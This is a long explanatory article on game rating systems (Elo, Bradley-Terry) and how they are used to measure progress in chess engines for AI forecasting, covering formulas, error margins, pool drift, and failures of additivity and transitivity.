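# Measuring machine intelligence with game ratings

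## What a game rating is and why forecasters use it

A game rating is a number that measures how well a player plays a particular game. The difference between two players' ratings is meant to predict the results of games between them. The best-known rating method, Elo, is named after Arpad Elo, a physics teacher in Milwaukee who devised it for chess around 1960. Chess federations use it to rate people, and hobbyists and programmers use it to rate chess programs. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence became interested in these ratings because few other measures of machine performance span decades and include humans on what at least looks like the same scale.

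A rating difference predicts an expected score, which is the average result over many games, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 0.91. Only the difference matters, so 1500 against 1300 gives the same forecast as 2800 against 2600, and adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no forecast. The scale's zero is therefore a convention, like the zero of longitude at Greenwich, and a rating of 2400 does not mean a player is twice as good as one rated 1200.

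The Stockfish project, which develops one of the strongest chess programs, explains in its FAQ that a match shows only the gap between two players. To turn such gaps into ratings, the keeper of a rating list must choose an anchor, which is a player or an average whose number is fixed in advance. A rating pool is a group of players whose ratings are based on their games with one another. Two pools with different anchors can give the same player very different numbers without either being wrong.

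### From Zermelo to Elo

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the idea behind game ratings in 1929 (some references give 1928). His paper, in English Zermelo (2001), *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, starts from chess tournaments in which all players meet each other a fixed number of times and are ranked by their number of wins. Zermelo instead gave each player a positive number, the playing strength, and assumed that a player's chance of beating an opponent equals the player's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A player with strength 3 would then beat a player with strength 1 in three games out of four. He estimated the strengths by finding the values that make the actual tournament results most probable.

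Hardly anyone took this up. The statistician Mark Glickman, a designer of rating systems, calls the paper "an isolated excursion" in *Introductory note to 1928* and thinks the field then lay mostly dormant for about 25 years. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently found the same model while comparing experimental treatments rather than chess players. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts how it was named after them. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their remark, important for later work built on ratings, that the logarithms of the strengths fall on a linear scale and that anyone comparing treatments should compare the logarithms. A chess rating is such a logarithm, scaled so that multiplying a player's strength by ten adds 400 points at any starting rating.

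Elo was a scientist who also chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation from 1959 to 1976. The federation adopted his system in 1960, and the world federation, FIDE, followed in 1971. Elo set out his method in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). His starting assumption differed slightly from Zermelo's. According to Prost (2012) in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, Elo assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve. The Bradley-Terry model implies a similar curve, the logistic, whose heavier tails give a heavy underdog a somewhat better chance of winning. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), part of a recent line of work applying the same mathematics to chatbots, notes that analysts usually prefer the logistic because it fits real data better and is easier to compute.

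### Landmarks for people, and separate lists for engines

The human landmarks below come from Prost, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), and the FIDE list in *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). AI Impacts is a research group that gathers historical evidence for AI forecasting.

| Rating | Landmark on the human scale |
|---|---|
| 800 | Beginner |
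| 1500 | Average club player |
| 2000 | National-level player |
| 2400 | International master |
| 2500 | Grandmaster, the highest title |
| 2840 | Magnus Carlsen, world number one, March 2026 |
| 2851 | Garry Kasparov's peak, 1999 |
| 2882 | Carlsen's peak, May 2014, the highest on record |

The grandmaster is rated 1,000 points above the club player, so the usual formula predicts that the club player will score the equivalent of about one win in 300 games between them.

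Game-playing programs, which programmers call engines, now have ratings around 4000, but they do not belong in the table. Pohl (2026) set Stockfish 19's rating at 3905 and uses it as the anchor for every other engine on his list. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because, he argues, no realistic human numbers exist for engines that have surpassed human players.

An engine's rating differs from list to list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) reports results from CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines against one another. Stockfish 18 has 4093 points on CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, 3829 on its list for Chess324, a different set of starting positions, and 3875 on Pohl's list. The gaps between engines vary much less. Stockfish 18 leads Dragon 3.3 by 95 points on both CCRL lists, and for nearly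 every version that appears on both, the gap to Stockfish 18 changes by less than 25 points. The exception is Halogen 16, which is 198 points behind in Fischer random chess and 121 behind in Chess324, so the conditions of play can change the gaps too.

Even experienced users are confused by this. In *Real engine ELO*, De Billoëz (2026) asked on a computer-chess forum how Stockfish 17.1 could have almost 3800 points in blitz games, which last a few minutes, and only 3600 in slower ones. He thought at least one figure must be wrong. John Kominek, who runs his own engine measurements, replied that the figures came from two unconnected pools, and that the ratings in each pool ranked its own players accurately.

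Engine ratings can be reliably linked to the human scale only if people play the engines and sometimes win or draw. The Stockfish project considers this almost impossible now, because someone would have to play long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins. The nearest substitute is a 2020 estimate by the Stockfish developers, which was not a match result, that version 11 on an ordinary four-core processor could play level with the human champion while using a thousandth of his thinking time.

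### How an engine picks a move

A chess engine chooses a move by searching ahead. It generates its own legal moves from the current position, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on. Programmers measure the depth of this search in plies, where a ply is one move by one side, so finding a forced checkmate in five moves takes a depth of nine. At the end of each line, the engine applies an evaluation, a rule that turns the position into a number, high if White stands better and low if Black does. Programmers wrote this rule by hand in older engines, but Stockfish has used a small neural network since 2020. The engine then works backwards through the tree, taking the highest number wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is, and plays the move with the best outcome against the best reply. It starts at depth 1 and repeats the process one ply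 deeper each time until the time for the move runs out.

Each position the engine examines is a node. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a full search multiplies its nodes by 30 at every ply and reaches 729 million at six plies. Engines search deeper by pruning, which means dropping lines that look unpromising. According to the Stockfish project, version 15.1 effectively considers about 1.5 moves per ply in deep searches. At that rate, a search fifty plies deep takes about 640 million nodes, roughly as many as a full search needs for six. Because pruning skips so many lines, however, Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that a full search would have found.

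Compute is the amount of calculation used to choose a move or, for engines that learn, to train the engine. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Playing Strength*, thinking time is roughly proportional to the number of nodes searched, which grows exponentially with depth. Each additional ply therefore multiplies the compute needed.

An engine can gain rating points from faster hardware, which examines more nodes in the same time, or from better software, which evaluates each node more accurately or spends less time on useless ones. Pohl's list shows the effect of software almost alone, because each older version of Stockfish played 3,000 games against Stockfish 19 on the same kind of computer with the same thinking time. The rating rose 94 points, from 3811 for Stockfish 16 (June 2023) to 3905 for Stockfish 19 (September 2026). A single change can add more than that. Doggers, in *Stockfish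 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports a gain of about 130 points for the version that introduced the neural network.

The size of such gains depends on who measures them and how. The Stockfish developers announced a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18, while Pohl, who gives each engine half an hour per game, finds 30. A software gain can also be expressed as an equivalent hardware gain. The Stockfish team says that a user who moves from version 14 to version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality, the same speedup as running version 14 on a computer six times as fast.

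Historical ratings usually combine gains from hardware and software. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has the oldest established list of engine ratings, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that its top ratings jumped in 2008 by about four years' worth of progress at the usual pace. That year, the SSDF moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz processor to a 2.4 GHz one with more memory, and an exceptionally strong new program, Rybka 3, joined the list. Two other lists jumped at about the same time although their hardware stayed the same, so the SSDF's new hardware cannot explain the whole jump. But the average program on the SSDF list also gained 120 points, which looks like an effect of the hardware. The SSDF's top ratings alone would not have been enough to separate the two effects.

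### Why forecasters turned to chess

Chess was a test problem for computing before computers could play it. Prost quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wrote in 1950 that a chess program was perhaps of no practical importance but might "act as a wedge" for more significant problems. Shannon also liked that chess moves range in quality from best to worst, rather than being simply right or wrong. Many people went further and took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, but that view needs separate arguments.

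Forecasters use game ratings to learn how fast machine performance grows, whether it grows steadily or in leaps, and how long machines take to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human. Nobody kept score for most skills, but in chess the SSDF has published ratings since the 1980s, and Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* dates CCRL and a similar project, CEGT, to 2005. AI Impacts used the SSDF ratings to check every year from 1984 to 2018 for sudden leaps and found none equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress.

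AI Impacts also estimated that chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range. By its dating, they entered the range in 1957, with a program at around 800 points, and passed the top of it in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list. That was above Kasparov's 2851 and the 2882 that Carlsen reached later. The top rating on the list had risen to 3558 by July 2020, and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) includes the first engine above 3600, Lc0 0.29.0, rated 3610 based on 297 games.

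The start and end dates of the 49-year span are both uncertain. The 1957 date comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts says it could not find his source. The 2006 date comes from comparing ratings from two different pools, although the Swedish testers tried to keep them aligned. In the thread that De Billoëz started, Kominek lists the occasions on which they lowered their entire list to match human ratings, by about 70 points in 1989 and another 100 in 2000. The top of the list rose by about 47 points a year between 2006 and 2020, so at that pace an error of 100 points in matching the list to human ratings would shift the crossing by about two years. If Moravec's starting point is right, the span is probably still roughly half a century despite such errors, but the crossing may not have happened in 2006.

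The better-known date is May 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It was the first time a computer had won a match against a reigning champion under standard tournament time controls. Kasparov had won their previous match, in 1996, by 4–2. *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the 1997 match as the point at which chess programs became superhuman, while AI Impacts' other study gives 2006, because winning a match does not imply a higher rating. The reasoning for the later date is better, since either side could have been the stronger after a one-point win over six games, and as late as 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, one of the strongest players of the time, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz. A rating based on hundreds or thousands of games is less affected by luck, which is much of its appeal to forecasters, though it introduces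 the problem of the anchor.

Anyone who cites this record of match results as evidence about machine intelligence has to address three issues for the claim to withstand criticism. They need to know whether a 100-point difference means the same near the top of the scale as near the bottom. They also need to know how much better hardware raises ratings, because gains from faster chips support a different forecast from gains that come from new ideas. Finally, they have to decide whether results in one game are evidence of anything beyond that game.

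## How to turn game results into a rating

A rating starts from Zermelo's playing strengths, one positive number g for each player. If program A has strength gA and program B has strength gB, A's expected score against B is

E = gA / (gA + gB)

Dividing the top and bottom of E = gA / (gA + gB) by gA gives E = 1 / (1 + gB/gA), so the forecast depends only on the ratio of the two strengths. Strengths of 3 and 1 give the same forecast as strengths of 300 and 100.

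Strengths soon become unwieldy. A player who is 2,000 points ahead of another has 100,000 times the other's strength, so rating lists give the logarithm instead. Coulom (2007), in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, uses the standard definition:

rating = 400 × log10(g)

Subtracting B's rating from A's gives the gap, D = 400 × log10(gA/gB), which means that gA/gB = 10^(D/400). Putting this ratio into the first formula makes the expected score depend on the gap alone:

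E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The United States federation applies this formula to its established players, as Glickman and Doan (2025) explain in *The US Chess Rating system*. Reversing the formula converts a match score into a rating difference. A program that scores E in a match leads by D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E)) points, so a score of 0.75 means a lead of about 191 points.

| Rating gap | Odds (ratio of strengths) | Expected score of the stronger player |
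|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 0.640 |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 0.760 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.909 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.990 |

Each additional rating point multiplies the odds by about 1.0058, so 120 points double them. Because the expected score cannot exceed 1, it rises more slowly as the lead grows. The first 100 points of a lead add 0.14 to it, while the 400 points between leads of 400 and 800 add only 0.08.

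The number 400 in the formula is a convention. Elo wanted a 200-point lead to mean a score of about three quarters, which requires odds of 3 to 1. With 400, the formula gives odds of the square root of 10, or about 3.16, to 1. The University at Buffalo's course notes on chess data, *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), joke that Elo in effect took the square root of 10 to be 3. The difference changes the expected score by less than one percentage point.

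An expected score also counts each draw as half a point, so it is not quite a chance of winning. A player who averages 0.75 points per game might win three games in four and lose the other, or win two and draw two. Other University at Buffalo notes therefore use "points expectation" rather than "win probability". The formula has no separate term for draws.

### The bell curve and the logistic curve

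Elo modeled a player's performances as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. The stronger player's performance minus the weaker player's then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points. The stronger player's expected score is the share of that curve above zero. For a 200-point rating gap, this gives 0.760, which matches the logistic formula to three decimal places.

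The logistic curve also follows from an assumption about performances, though a less familiar one. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, in the magazine Chance, derives it by assuming that each player's performance follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that statisticians use for extreme values such as the highest flood of a year. If the two players' distributions have the same spread, the difference between their performances follows the logistic curve exactly.

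The two curves differ noticeably when one player is much stronger than the other. At a gap of 800 points, the bell curve predicts that the weaker player will score about one point in 430 games, while the logistic curve predicts one in 101. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023) still contain a conversion table based on Elo's curve, which converts a score of 99% to a lead of 677 points. The logistic formula converts the same score to 798 points, so the two conventions differ by about 120 points even when the score is measured perfectly.

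Many rating lists now use the logistic curve because it fits better and its arithmetic is simpler. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) adds a mathematical reason related to how federations update ratings.

### Updating a rating after each game

The method most chess players know changes a rating a little after every result:

new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score)

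K, the step size, is the largest number of points a single game can move a rating. Suppose a player rated 1500 meets one rated 1700 and K is 20. The weaker player's expected score is 0.24, so a win adds 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points, a draw adds 5.2 and a loss subtracts 4.8. If both players have the same K, the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. If the ratings are already right, the gains and losses cancel out on average.

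FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers until they have completed 30 games, 20 for players below 2400, and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. Juniors keep a K of 40 while their ratings are below 2300. The United States federation once used 32, 24 or 16, depending on the player's rating. It now adds the number of earlier games behind the rating (adjusted for reliability and capped at 50) to the number in the current event, and divides 800 by the total. In Glickman and Doan's examples, K is 80 for a player with six earlier games and four new ones, and 13.3 for one with fifty earlier games and ten new ones.

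Elo presented the update as a sensible correction and did not derive it from a statistical principle. Szczecinski shows that each update is a small step towards the ratings that make the observed results most probable. The step follows the rate at which the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to a game's actual result changes with the player's rating. With the logistic curve, that rate is (score − expected score) divided by 174, a constant that comes from 400 and base 10. The logistic is the only curve for which the update is exactly proportional to the rate, though the approximation is close with Elo's bell curve.

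A large K makes ratings respond quickly but also makes them noisy. Szczecinski ran 200 simulations of 30 players whose true skills never changed. With an average K of 20, a rating took about 35 games to cover most of the distance to its correct level and 70 to 104 games to more or less reach it. After that, it kept fluctuating around that level with a standard deviation of about 42 points, however many more games the player played. With a K of 60, ratings reached the correct level sooner but fluctuated with a standard deviation of about 76 points.

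By his rule of thumb, we can be about 84% confident that one player is stronger than another if their ratings differ by more than the square root of 174 × K. For FIDE's K of 10, that is 42 points, more than the gap between neighbours near the top of its list. Noisy ratings also exaggerate differences. In the simulation with a K of 60, a gap of 145 points between two published ratings corresponded to a true gap of about 100.

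### Fitting all the games at once

People improve and decline, so it makes sense for a federation to give old results less weight. But a particular version of a chess program on a particular computer does not change, so giving its old results less weight discards good evidence and makes its rating depend on the order of the games. For programs, it is better to keep every result and calculate all the ratings together.

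Zermelo's method, which statisticians call maximum likelihood, chooses the ratings that make the whole record of results most probable. The model assigns a probability to each result, and multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the record. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, use this fit to define an Elo score once results have settled down. They point out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged, which is why a rating list needs an anchor.

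At the best fit, every player's actual total score equals the total of that player's expected scores. If a program had scored more than its rating implied, raising the rating would make the record more probable, so the fit would not yet be the best one. The usual way to find the solution is an algorithm called minorization-maximization, which Coulom applies by starting every strength at 1 and repeatedly replacing it:

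new g = total score / sum over all opponents of [games against that opponent / (g + opponent's g)]

In 2004, Hunter proposed efficient versions of this for the wider family of Bradley-Terry models, according to *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010). The problem is convex, as *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) explains, so a search that keeps improving the fit cannot get stuck at a second-best answer.

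In an invented tournament, programs A, B and C play 100 games in each pairing. A beats B by 70 points to 30, B beats C by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 80 to 20. Over 200 games each, A scores 150 points, B 100 and C 50.

With every strength at 1, the formula gives A a new strength of 150 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1.5. B stays at 1 and C falls to 0.5. A is now three times as strong as C, a gap of 191 points. After a second round, the strengths are about 1.67, 0.94 and 0.43, and the gap is 236 points. After a third, the gap is 250. The changes shrink each round until the gap settles at 263 points, with B exactly halfway between A and C.

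| Pairing | Actual score | Score expected from the fit | Gap from this pairing alone | Gap in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70 | 68.1 | 147 | 131 |
| B against C | 70 | 68.1 | 147 | 131 |
| A against C | 80 | 81.9 | 241 | 263 |

A's expected scores add up to 68.1 + 81.9 = 150, which matches its actual total. If we anchor the scale by setting C's rating to 2000, B's rating is 2131 and A's is 2263.

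In the fourth column, the matches through B put A 294 points ahead of C, but the direct match puts A only 241 ahead. No set of three ratings can reproduce all three scores, so the fitted ratings only approximate them. The discrepancy might be due to luck, or the model's assumption that gaps add up might be wrong for these programs. Telling the two apart requires an error margin.

The same procedure works for much larger pools. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained programs to play the board games Connect Four and Pentago, and used Coulom's software, BayesElo, to rate pools of 1,326 and 714 programs. But if a pool splits into two groups that never play each other, the results contain no information about the gap between the groups.

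### How many games a rating needs

Two equal programs that never draw produce scores of 0 and 1 with equal frequency, so each game's score has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over n games has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 0.98/√n. To convert this margin into points, divide it by the slope of the expected-score curve. At an even score, one extra rating point raises the expected score by about 0.00144, so

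95% margin ≈ 680 / √n points

A hundred games give a margin of 68 points either way, and a thousand give 22. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 4,600 games, and reducing it to 1 point would take more than 460,000. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games.

Draws reduce the margin of error because they make the scores less scattered. If equal players draw a fraction d of their games, the margin is multiplied by √(1 − d), so it halves when three games in four are draws. *US Chess Ratings*, Glickman's web page of work for the federation, includes a plot of 1997 games between closely rated players in which draws become more common as ratings rise. Strong engines also draw often, so a formula that ignores draws will usually overstate their margin of error.

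These margins let us check some results from the previous section. Pohl's 30-point gain for Stockfish 19 over Stockfish 18 comes from 3,000 games, which gives a margin of at most about 12 points, so the gain is real under his conditions. Lc0's rating of 3610, the first above 3600 on the Swedish list, comes from only 297 games. The margin would be about 40 points without draws and about 18 even with 80% draws, so Lc0's true rating could have been below 3600. Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win over Kasparov converts to a lead of 58 points, with a margin of roughly 200 points even if half of the games were draws.

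In the invented tournament, the 70–30 scores each have a margin of about 74 points, and the 80–20 score has one of about 85. The direct and indirect estimates differed by 53 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the margin for that difference is about 135 points. Luck alone could explain the difference, and 100 games per pairing are far too few to tell whether the model fails for these programs.

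The calculation accounts only for luck. It assumes that the games are independent, but two programs that always choose the same move in the same position will repeat a game if they start it the same way twice, and the repeat adds no information. It also leaves out any error in the anchor.

Some rating systems publish each rating with its uncertainty. Glickman's Glicko system, for example, extends Elo's method by tracking how uncertain each player's rating is.

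### Why lopsided matches are poor evidence

The margin of 680/√n applies only near an even score. When one side wins nearly every game, the expected-score curve is almost flat, so a tiny change in score corresponds to a large change in rating.

In a match of 100 games, a change in the score from 50–50 to 51–49 moves the estimated rating gap by 7 points. A change from 98–2 to 99–1 moves it by 122 points, from 676 to 798. One lucky win by the weaker program can therefore change the estimate by more than the rating gap between versions of Stockfish released several years apart. Measuring a 400-point gap to within 10 points takes about 14,000 games if none are drawn, and measuring an 800-point gap as precisely takes about 118,000.

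If one player wins every game, there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate of the rating gap, because each increase in the winner's rating makes the result slightly more probable. A 100–0 result is consistent with any lead of more than about 600 points. In its regulations, FIDE calls the gap for a score of 0% or 100% "necessarily indeterminate" and lists 800 points as a placeholder.

A common remedy is to add imaginary results. Coulom gives every player he rates one virtual win and one virtual loss against an opponent of strength 1, which keeps every rating finite. FIDE gives each new player two hypothetical draws against opponents rated 1800. A newcomer who wins their first five games against opponents who average 1800 therefore has six points from seven games and an initial rating of 2109. This is a reasonable guess, but much of it comes from the rule rather than the games played. The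 imaginary games matter less as real ones accumulate, unless the real ones are all wins.

Lopsided games have also caused trouble at the top of human chess. FIDE used to treat any rating gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400, so a grandmaster with a K of 10 gained at least 0.8 points for beating anyone. According to ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025), Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points by winning 11 games out of 11 against opponents rated no higher than 2250. Since October 2025, FIDE has used the true gap for players rated 2650 and above. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a 2650 player facing a 1900 player. The favourite's expected score is now 100%, so the favourite gains nothing for a win, loses five points for a draw and loses ten for a defeat.

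People who rate programs can avoid such pairings by matching both programs against a third of intermediate strength. If the third program's rating is halfway across an 800-point gap, the two 400-point matches need about 56,000 games in total for a margin of 10 points, less than half as many as the direct match. Adding more steps eventually stops helping, because every match adds its own error. With twenty steps of 100 points, each measured with a margin of 10, the margin for the whole gap is about 45 points. This method also relies on additivity, the assumption that the gaps along the way add up to the gap between the ends.

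### From rating points to a power law

Forecasters often plot a program's rating against compute, with each step along the horizontal axis standing for ten times as much compute as the last. Suppose the points fall on a straight line and the rating rises by a points per step. Then, for compute C,

rating = a × log10(C) + constant

The playing strength behind a rating is 10^(rating/400). Putting the line into that expression gives

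g = constant × C^(a/400)

so playing strength grows as compute to the power a/400. The logarithmic definition of a rating that this relies on is Coulom's, and Neumann and Gros, who credit him for it, state the rule itself. They also give the forecast that follows for two programs on the same line, which depends only on the ratio of their compute:

E = 1 / (1 + (CB/CA)^(a/400))

Doubling compute adds a × log10(2), or about 0.30 × a, rating points. Three hypothetical slopes illustrate this rule, and the measured slopes come later.

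| Points per tenfold increase in compute (a) | Power of compute (a/400) | Gain per doubling | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.586 |
| 400 | 1 | 120 | 0.667 |
| 800 | 2 | 241 | 0.800 |

At a slope of 400, playing strength is proportional to compute, and a program with twice its opponent's compute scores two thirds of the points. Below 400, strength grows more slowly than compute, and above 400 it grows faster.

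The anchor has no effect on the power, because moving every rating up or down changes only the constant, but errors in the slope do affect the power. If two programs differ tenfold in compute and the rating gap between them has a margin of error of 10 points, the power has a margin of error of 0.025. The rule holds only over the range where the line is straight. Within that range, saying that rating rises with the logarithm of compute is equivalent to saying that playing strength rises as a power of compute, so no match result could support one claim over the other.

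## How to check that the scale means the same thing throughout

In the power law above, a rating difference of 100 points stands for the same ratio of playing strengths at any level and in any year. The rating calculation doesn't guarantee this. It produces a rating for every player even when the game results contradict the underlying model, so anyone who uses rating differences also has to check that the model fits the results. The scale can fail in five ways, each with its own symptom.

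| What has to hold | Symptom when it fails |
|---|---|
| A rating means the same strength in every pool and year | Players with equal ratings from different pools or years do not play equally well |
| Gaps add up | A's lead over C in direct games differs from A's lead through B by more than luck allows |
| There are no cycles | Ratings change when the pairings change, although no player has changed |
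| Enough games have a winner | Gaps shrink although one side still wins nearly all the games that are not draws |
| Gains carry over to other opponents | A new version beats the old one by more than its results against unrelated programs imply |

### Pools that drift apart

A rating point is roughly the same size in FIDE ratings, the engine lists and online sites such as Lichess, but the scales are offset from one another, so the same person's Lichess and FIDE ratings can differ by a couple of hundred points. This does little harm as long as many people play in both pools, because we can use their two ratings to convert between the scales.

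Engines and people no longer play the games needed to link their ratings. The Stockfish project points out that a person would need at least a handful of draws and wins against an engine to measure the gap. If the engine were 1,000 points stronger than the best human, the human would draw about one game in 158 and lose the rest. Five draws would take about 800 games, and the 95% range for the gap would still be about 340 points wide.

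A small group's ratings can also stop being comparable with those in the rest of its federation. Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, describes Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner who organised many events among a few low-rated inmates. In 1997 Bloodgood reached second place on the United States list with a rating of 2789. A writer who examined his games put his real strength at 2300 at most.

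Comparisons between years are harder still, because nobody can play against a grandmaster as he was in 1990. Testers can, however, run an engine from 1990, which is one advantage of rating programs. If every player improves by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same, so their ratings don't change. Detecting the improvement then requires a measure other than ratings.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, used draws, which are more common between stronger players, to check whether ratings kept the same meaning over time. In a set of 3.9 million games, they compared those played before the Covid pandemic with those played from September 2021 onwards. The share of draws rose from about 24% to 28%, while the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928. The increase was also about four percentage points when the same two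 players met in both periods with the same colours, so a change in who was playing does not explain it. By their conversion, players rated 2000 after the pandemic drew as often as players rated 2144 before it, and players rated 1700 drew as often as players rated 1906. The 300 points between 1700 and 2000 therefore correspond to only 238 points on the older scale, so the size of a rating point may have changed as well as the overall level.

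Ben-Moshe and Genesove think the likely cause is Stockfish 12, a free engine with a neural network that came out in September 2020 and gave everyone a better engine to train with. But they have no data on moves or on who used an engine, and the pandemic came at the same time. Players may also have become more willing to agree to draws, which could produce part of the pattern.

*The Elo ratings* (Voigt, 2021) describes how two chess masters, Martin Voigt and Dirk Sebastian, used Stockfish to check every move in more than 300,000 games and measured how much worse each move was than the engine's choice. Players with the same rating made smaller errors in 2019 than in 2000. Errors at a given rating changed little between 1993 and 2004, then fell after FIDE lowered its minimum rating to 1600. Voigt attributes the fall to young players, who now enter the list early with low ratings and take points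 from established players as they improve. The measure ignores how difficult a position is, as he acknowledges, but that matters less for an average over so many games.

The same process can stretch the scale. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a report for FIDE, Sonas (2023) found that favourites had scored well below their expected scores since January 2022. He concluded that ratings had spread too far apart and that the pool was about 110 million points short. He proposed compressing the range from 1000 to 2000 into 1400 to 2000, which gives a player rated 1500 about 200 extra points. In 2024 FIDE raised its minimum rating to 1400 and gave points to players rated below 2000, so a series of human ratings that crosses that year has an artificial jump. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* reports that the average rating has since fallen by about one point a month, although newcomers with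 low ratings could account for some of the fall.

The evidence is less clear at the top. Howard says that studies of moves find a 2700 player today as strong as a 2700 player in 1971, which conflicts with Voigt's finding that players of equal rating have improved since 2000. Chessdom's *Deflation. The 2700 club is at its lowest number since 2011* counted 47 players above 2700 in July 2017, and Howard counts 35 in July 2026. The drop could reflect deflation or a weaker generation of players. Neither explanation supports the common suspicion that today's high ratings are inflated.

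For forecasters, drift matters most in the lower and middle human range. A shift of 150 or 200 points there can change the year in which a program appears to have reached club level. An engine's rating of 2000 from the 1980s and a person's rating of 2000 from 2023 should not go on the same graph without a correction.

### Gaps that do not add up

Additivity can fail even within one pool in one year. It is easy to confuse with transitivity, a weaker condition which requires only that A beats C, by any margin, whenever A beats B and B beats C. Bertrand and colleagues show that the rating model can fail even when a game is perfectly transitive.

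In their example, player 1 beats both of the others with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. Both probabilities are above one half, so the correct order is 1, 2, 3. But the fitted ratings can put player 2 first when γ is only a little above one half and δ is close to 1. With γ = 0.6, δ = 0.9, 100 games in each pairing and no draws, player 1 wins 60 + 60 = 120 games, player 2 wins 40 + 90 = 130, and player 3 wins 40 + 10 = 50. Because the best fit matches every player's total wins, player 2 must have the highest rating.

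| Pairing | Wins for the first player | Wins expected from the fit | Gap from this pairing alone | Gap in the fit (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 60 | 46.4 | +70 | −25 |
| 1 against 3 | 60 | 73.6 | +70 | +178 |
| 2 against 3 | 90 | 76.4 | +382 | +204 |

The fit rates player 2 25 points above player 1, even though player 1 beats everybody, so it picks the wrong favourite in the match between them. Additivity would require player 1 to lead player 3 by 70 + 382 = 452 points, but the lead in their direct games is 70. Luck could explain the 53-point discrepancy in the previous section's invented tournament. Here the discrepancy is 382 points, with a 95% margin of about 150, so luck is not a plausible explanation and more games would only confirm the contradiction.

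Bertrand and colleagues repair the model by giving each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. The gap between two players is the difference in their strengths multiplied by both consistencies. A highly consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In the example, strengths of 252, 152 and 0 with consistencies of 0.28, 2.52 and 1 reproduce all three results. Player 1 is the strongest, but its low consistency means it wins only narrowly, even against the weakest opponent.

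They also applied the method to real games, including 4.7 million Lichess chess games between strong players. Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the results were fully transitive. Results from StarCraft II, a computer war game, were less transitive, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. The chess result supports using ratings to rank players, but it does not show that rating gaps add up. A forecaster needs them to add up when comparing a program from 1985 with one from 2025 through a chain of a dozen others. The safest check is to play some matches between programs that are not neighbors in the chain and compare the direct gap with the sum of the gaps along it.

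### Cycles and the choice of opponents

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case in which a single rating per player cannot work. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so whichever has the highest rating, or ties for it, always loses to one of the others. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that the fit gives all three the same rating and forecasts 0.5 for every game, even though the result of every game between different choices is certain.

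The ratings come out equal only if the three meet equally often. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that whenever gaps do not add up, at least two schedules of pairings lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules in which only one chain of opponents connects any two players, so the difference between two players' ratings has to equal the sum of the gaps along their chain. If the gaps do not add up, there are two chains between the same players with different sums, and schedules built on those chains give different ratings.

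Suppose A beats B in 75% of games, B beats C in 75% and C beats A in 75%, which makes each gap 191 points. With the average rating anchored at 2000, the schedule alone decides who is best:

| Pairings played | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 2000 | 2000 | 2000 |
| A–B and B–C | 2191 | 2000 | 1809 |
| B–C and C–A | 1809 | 2191 | 2000 |
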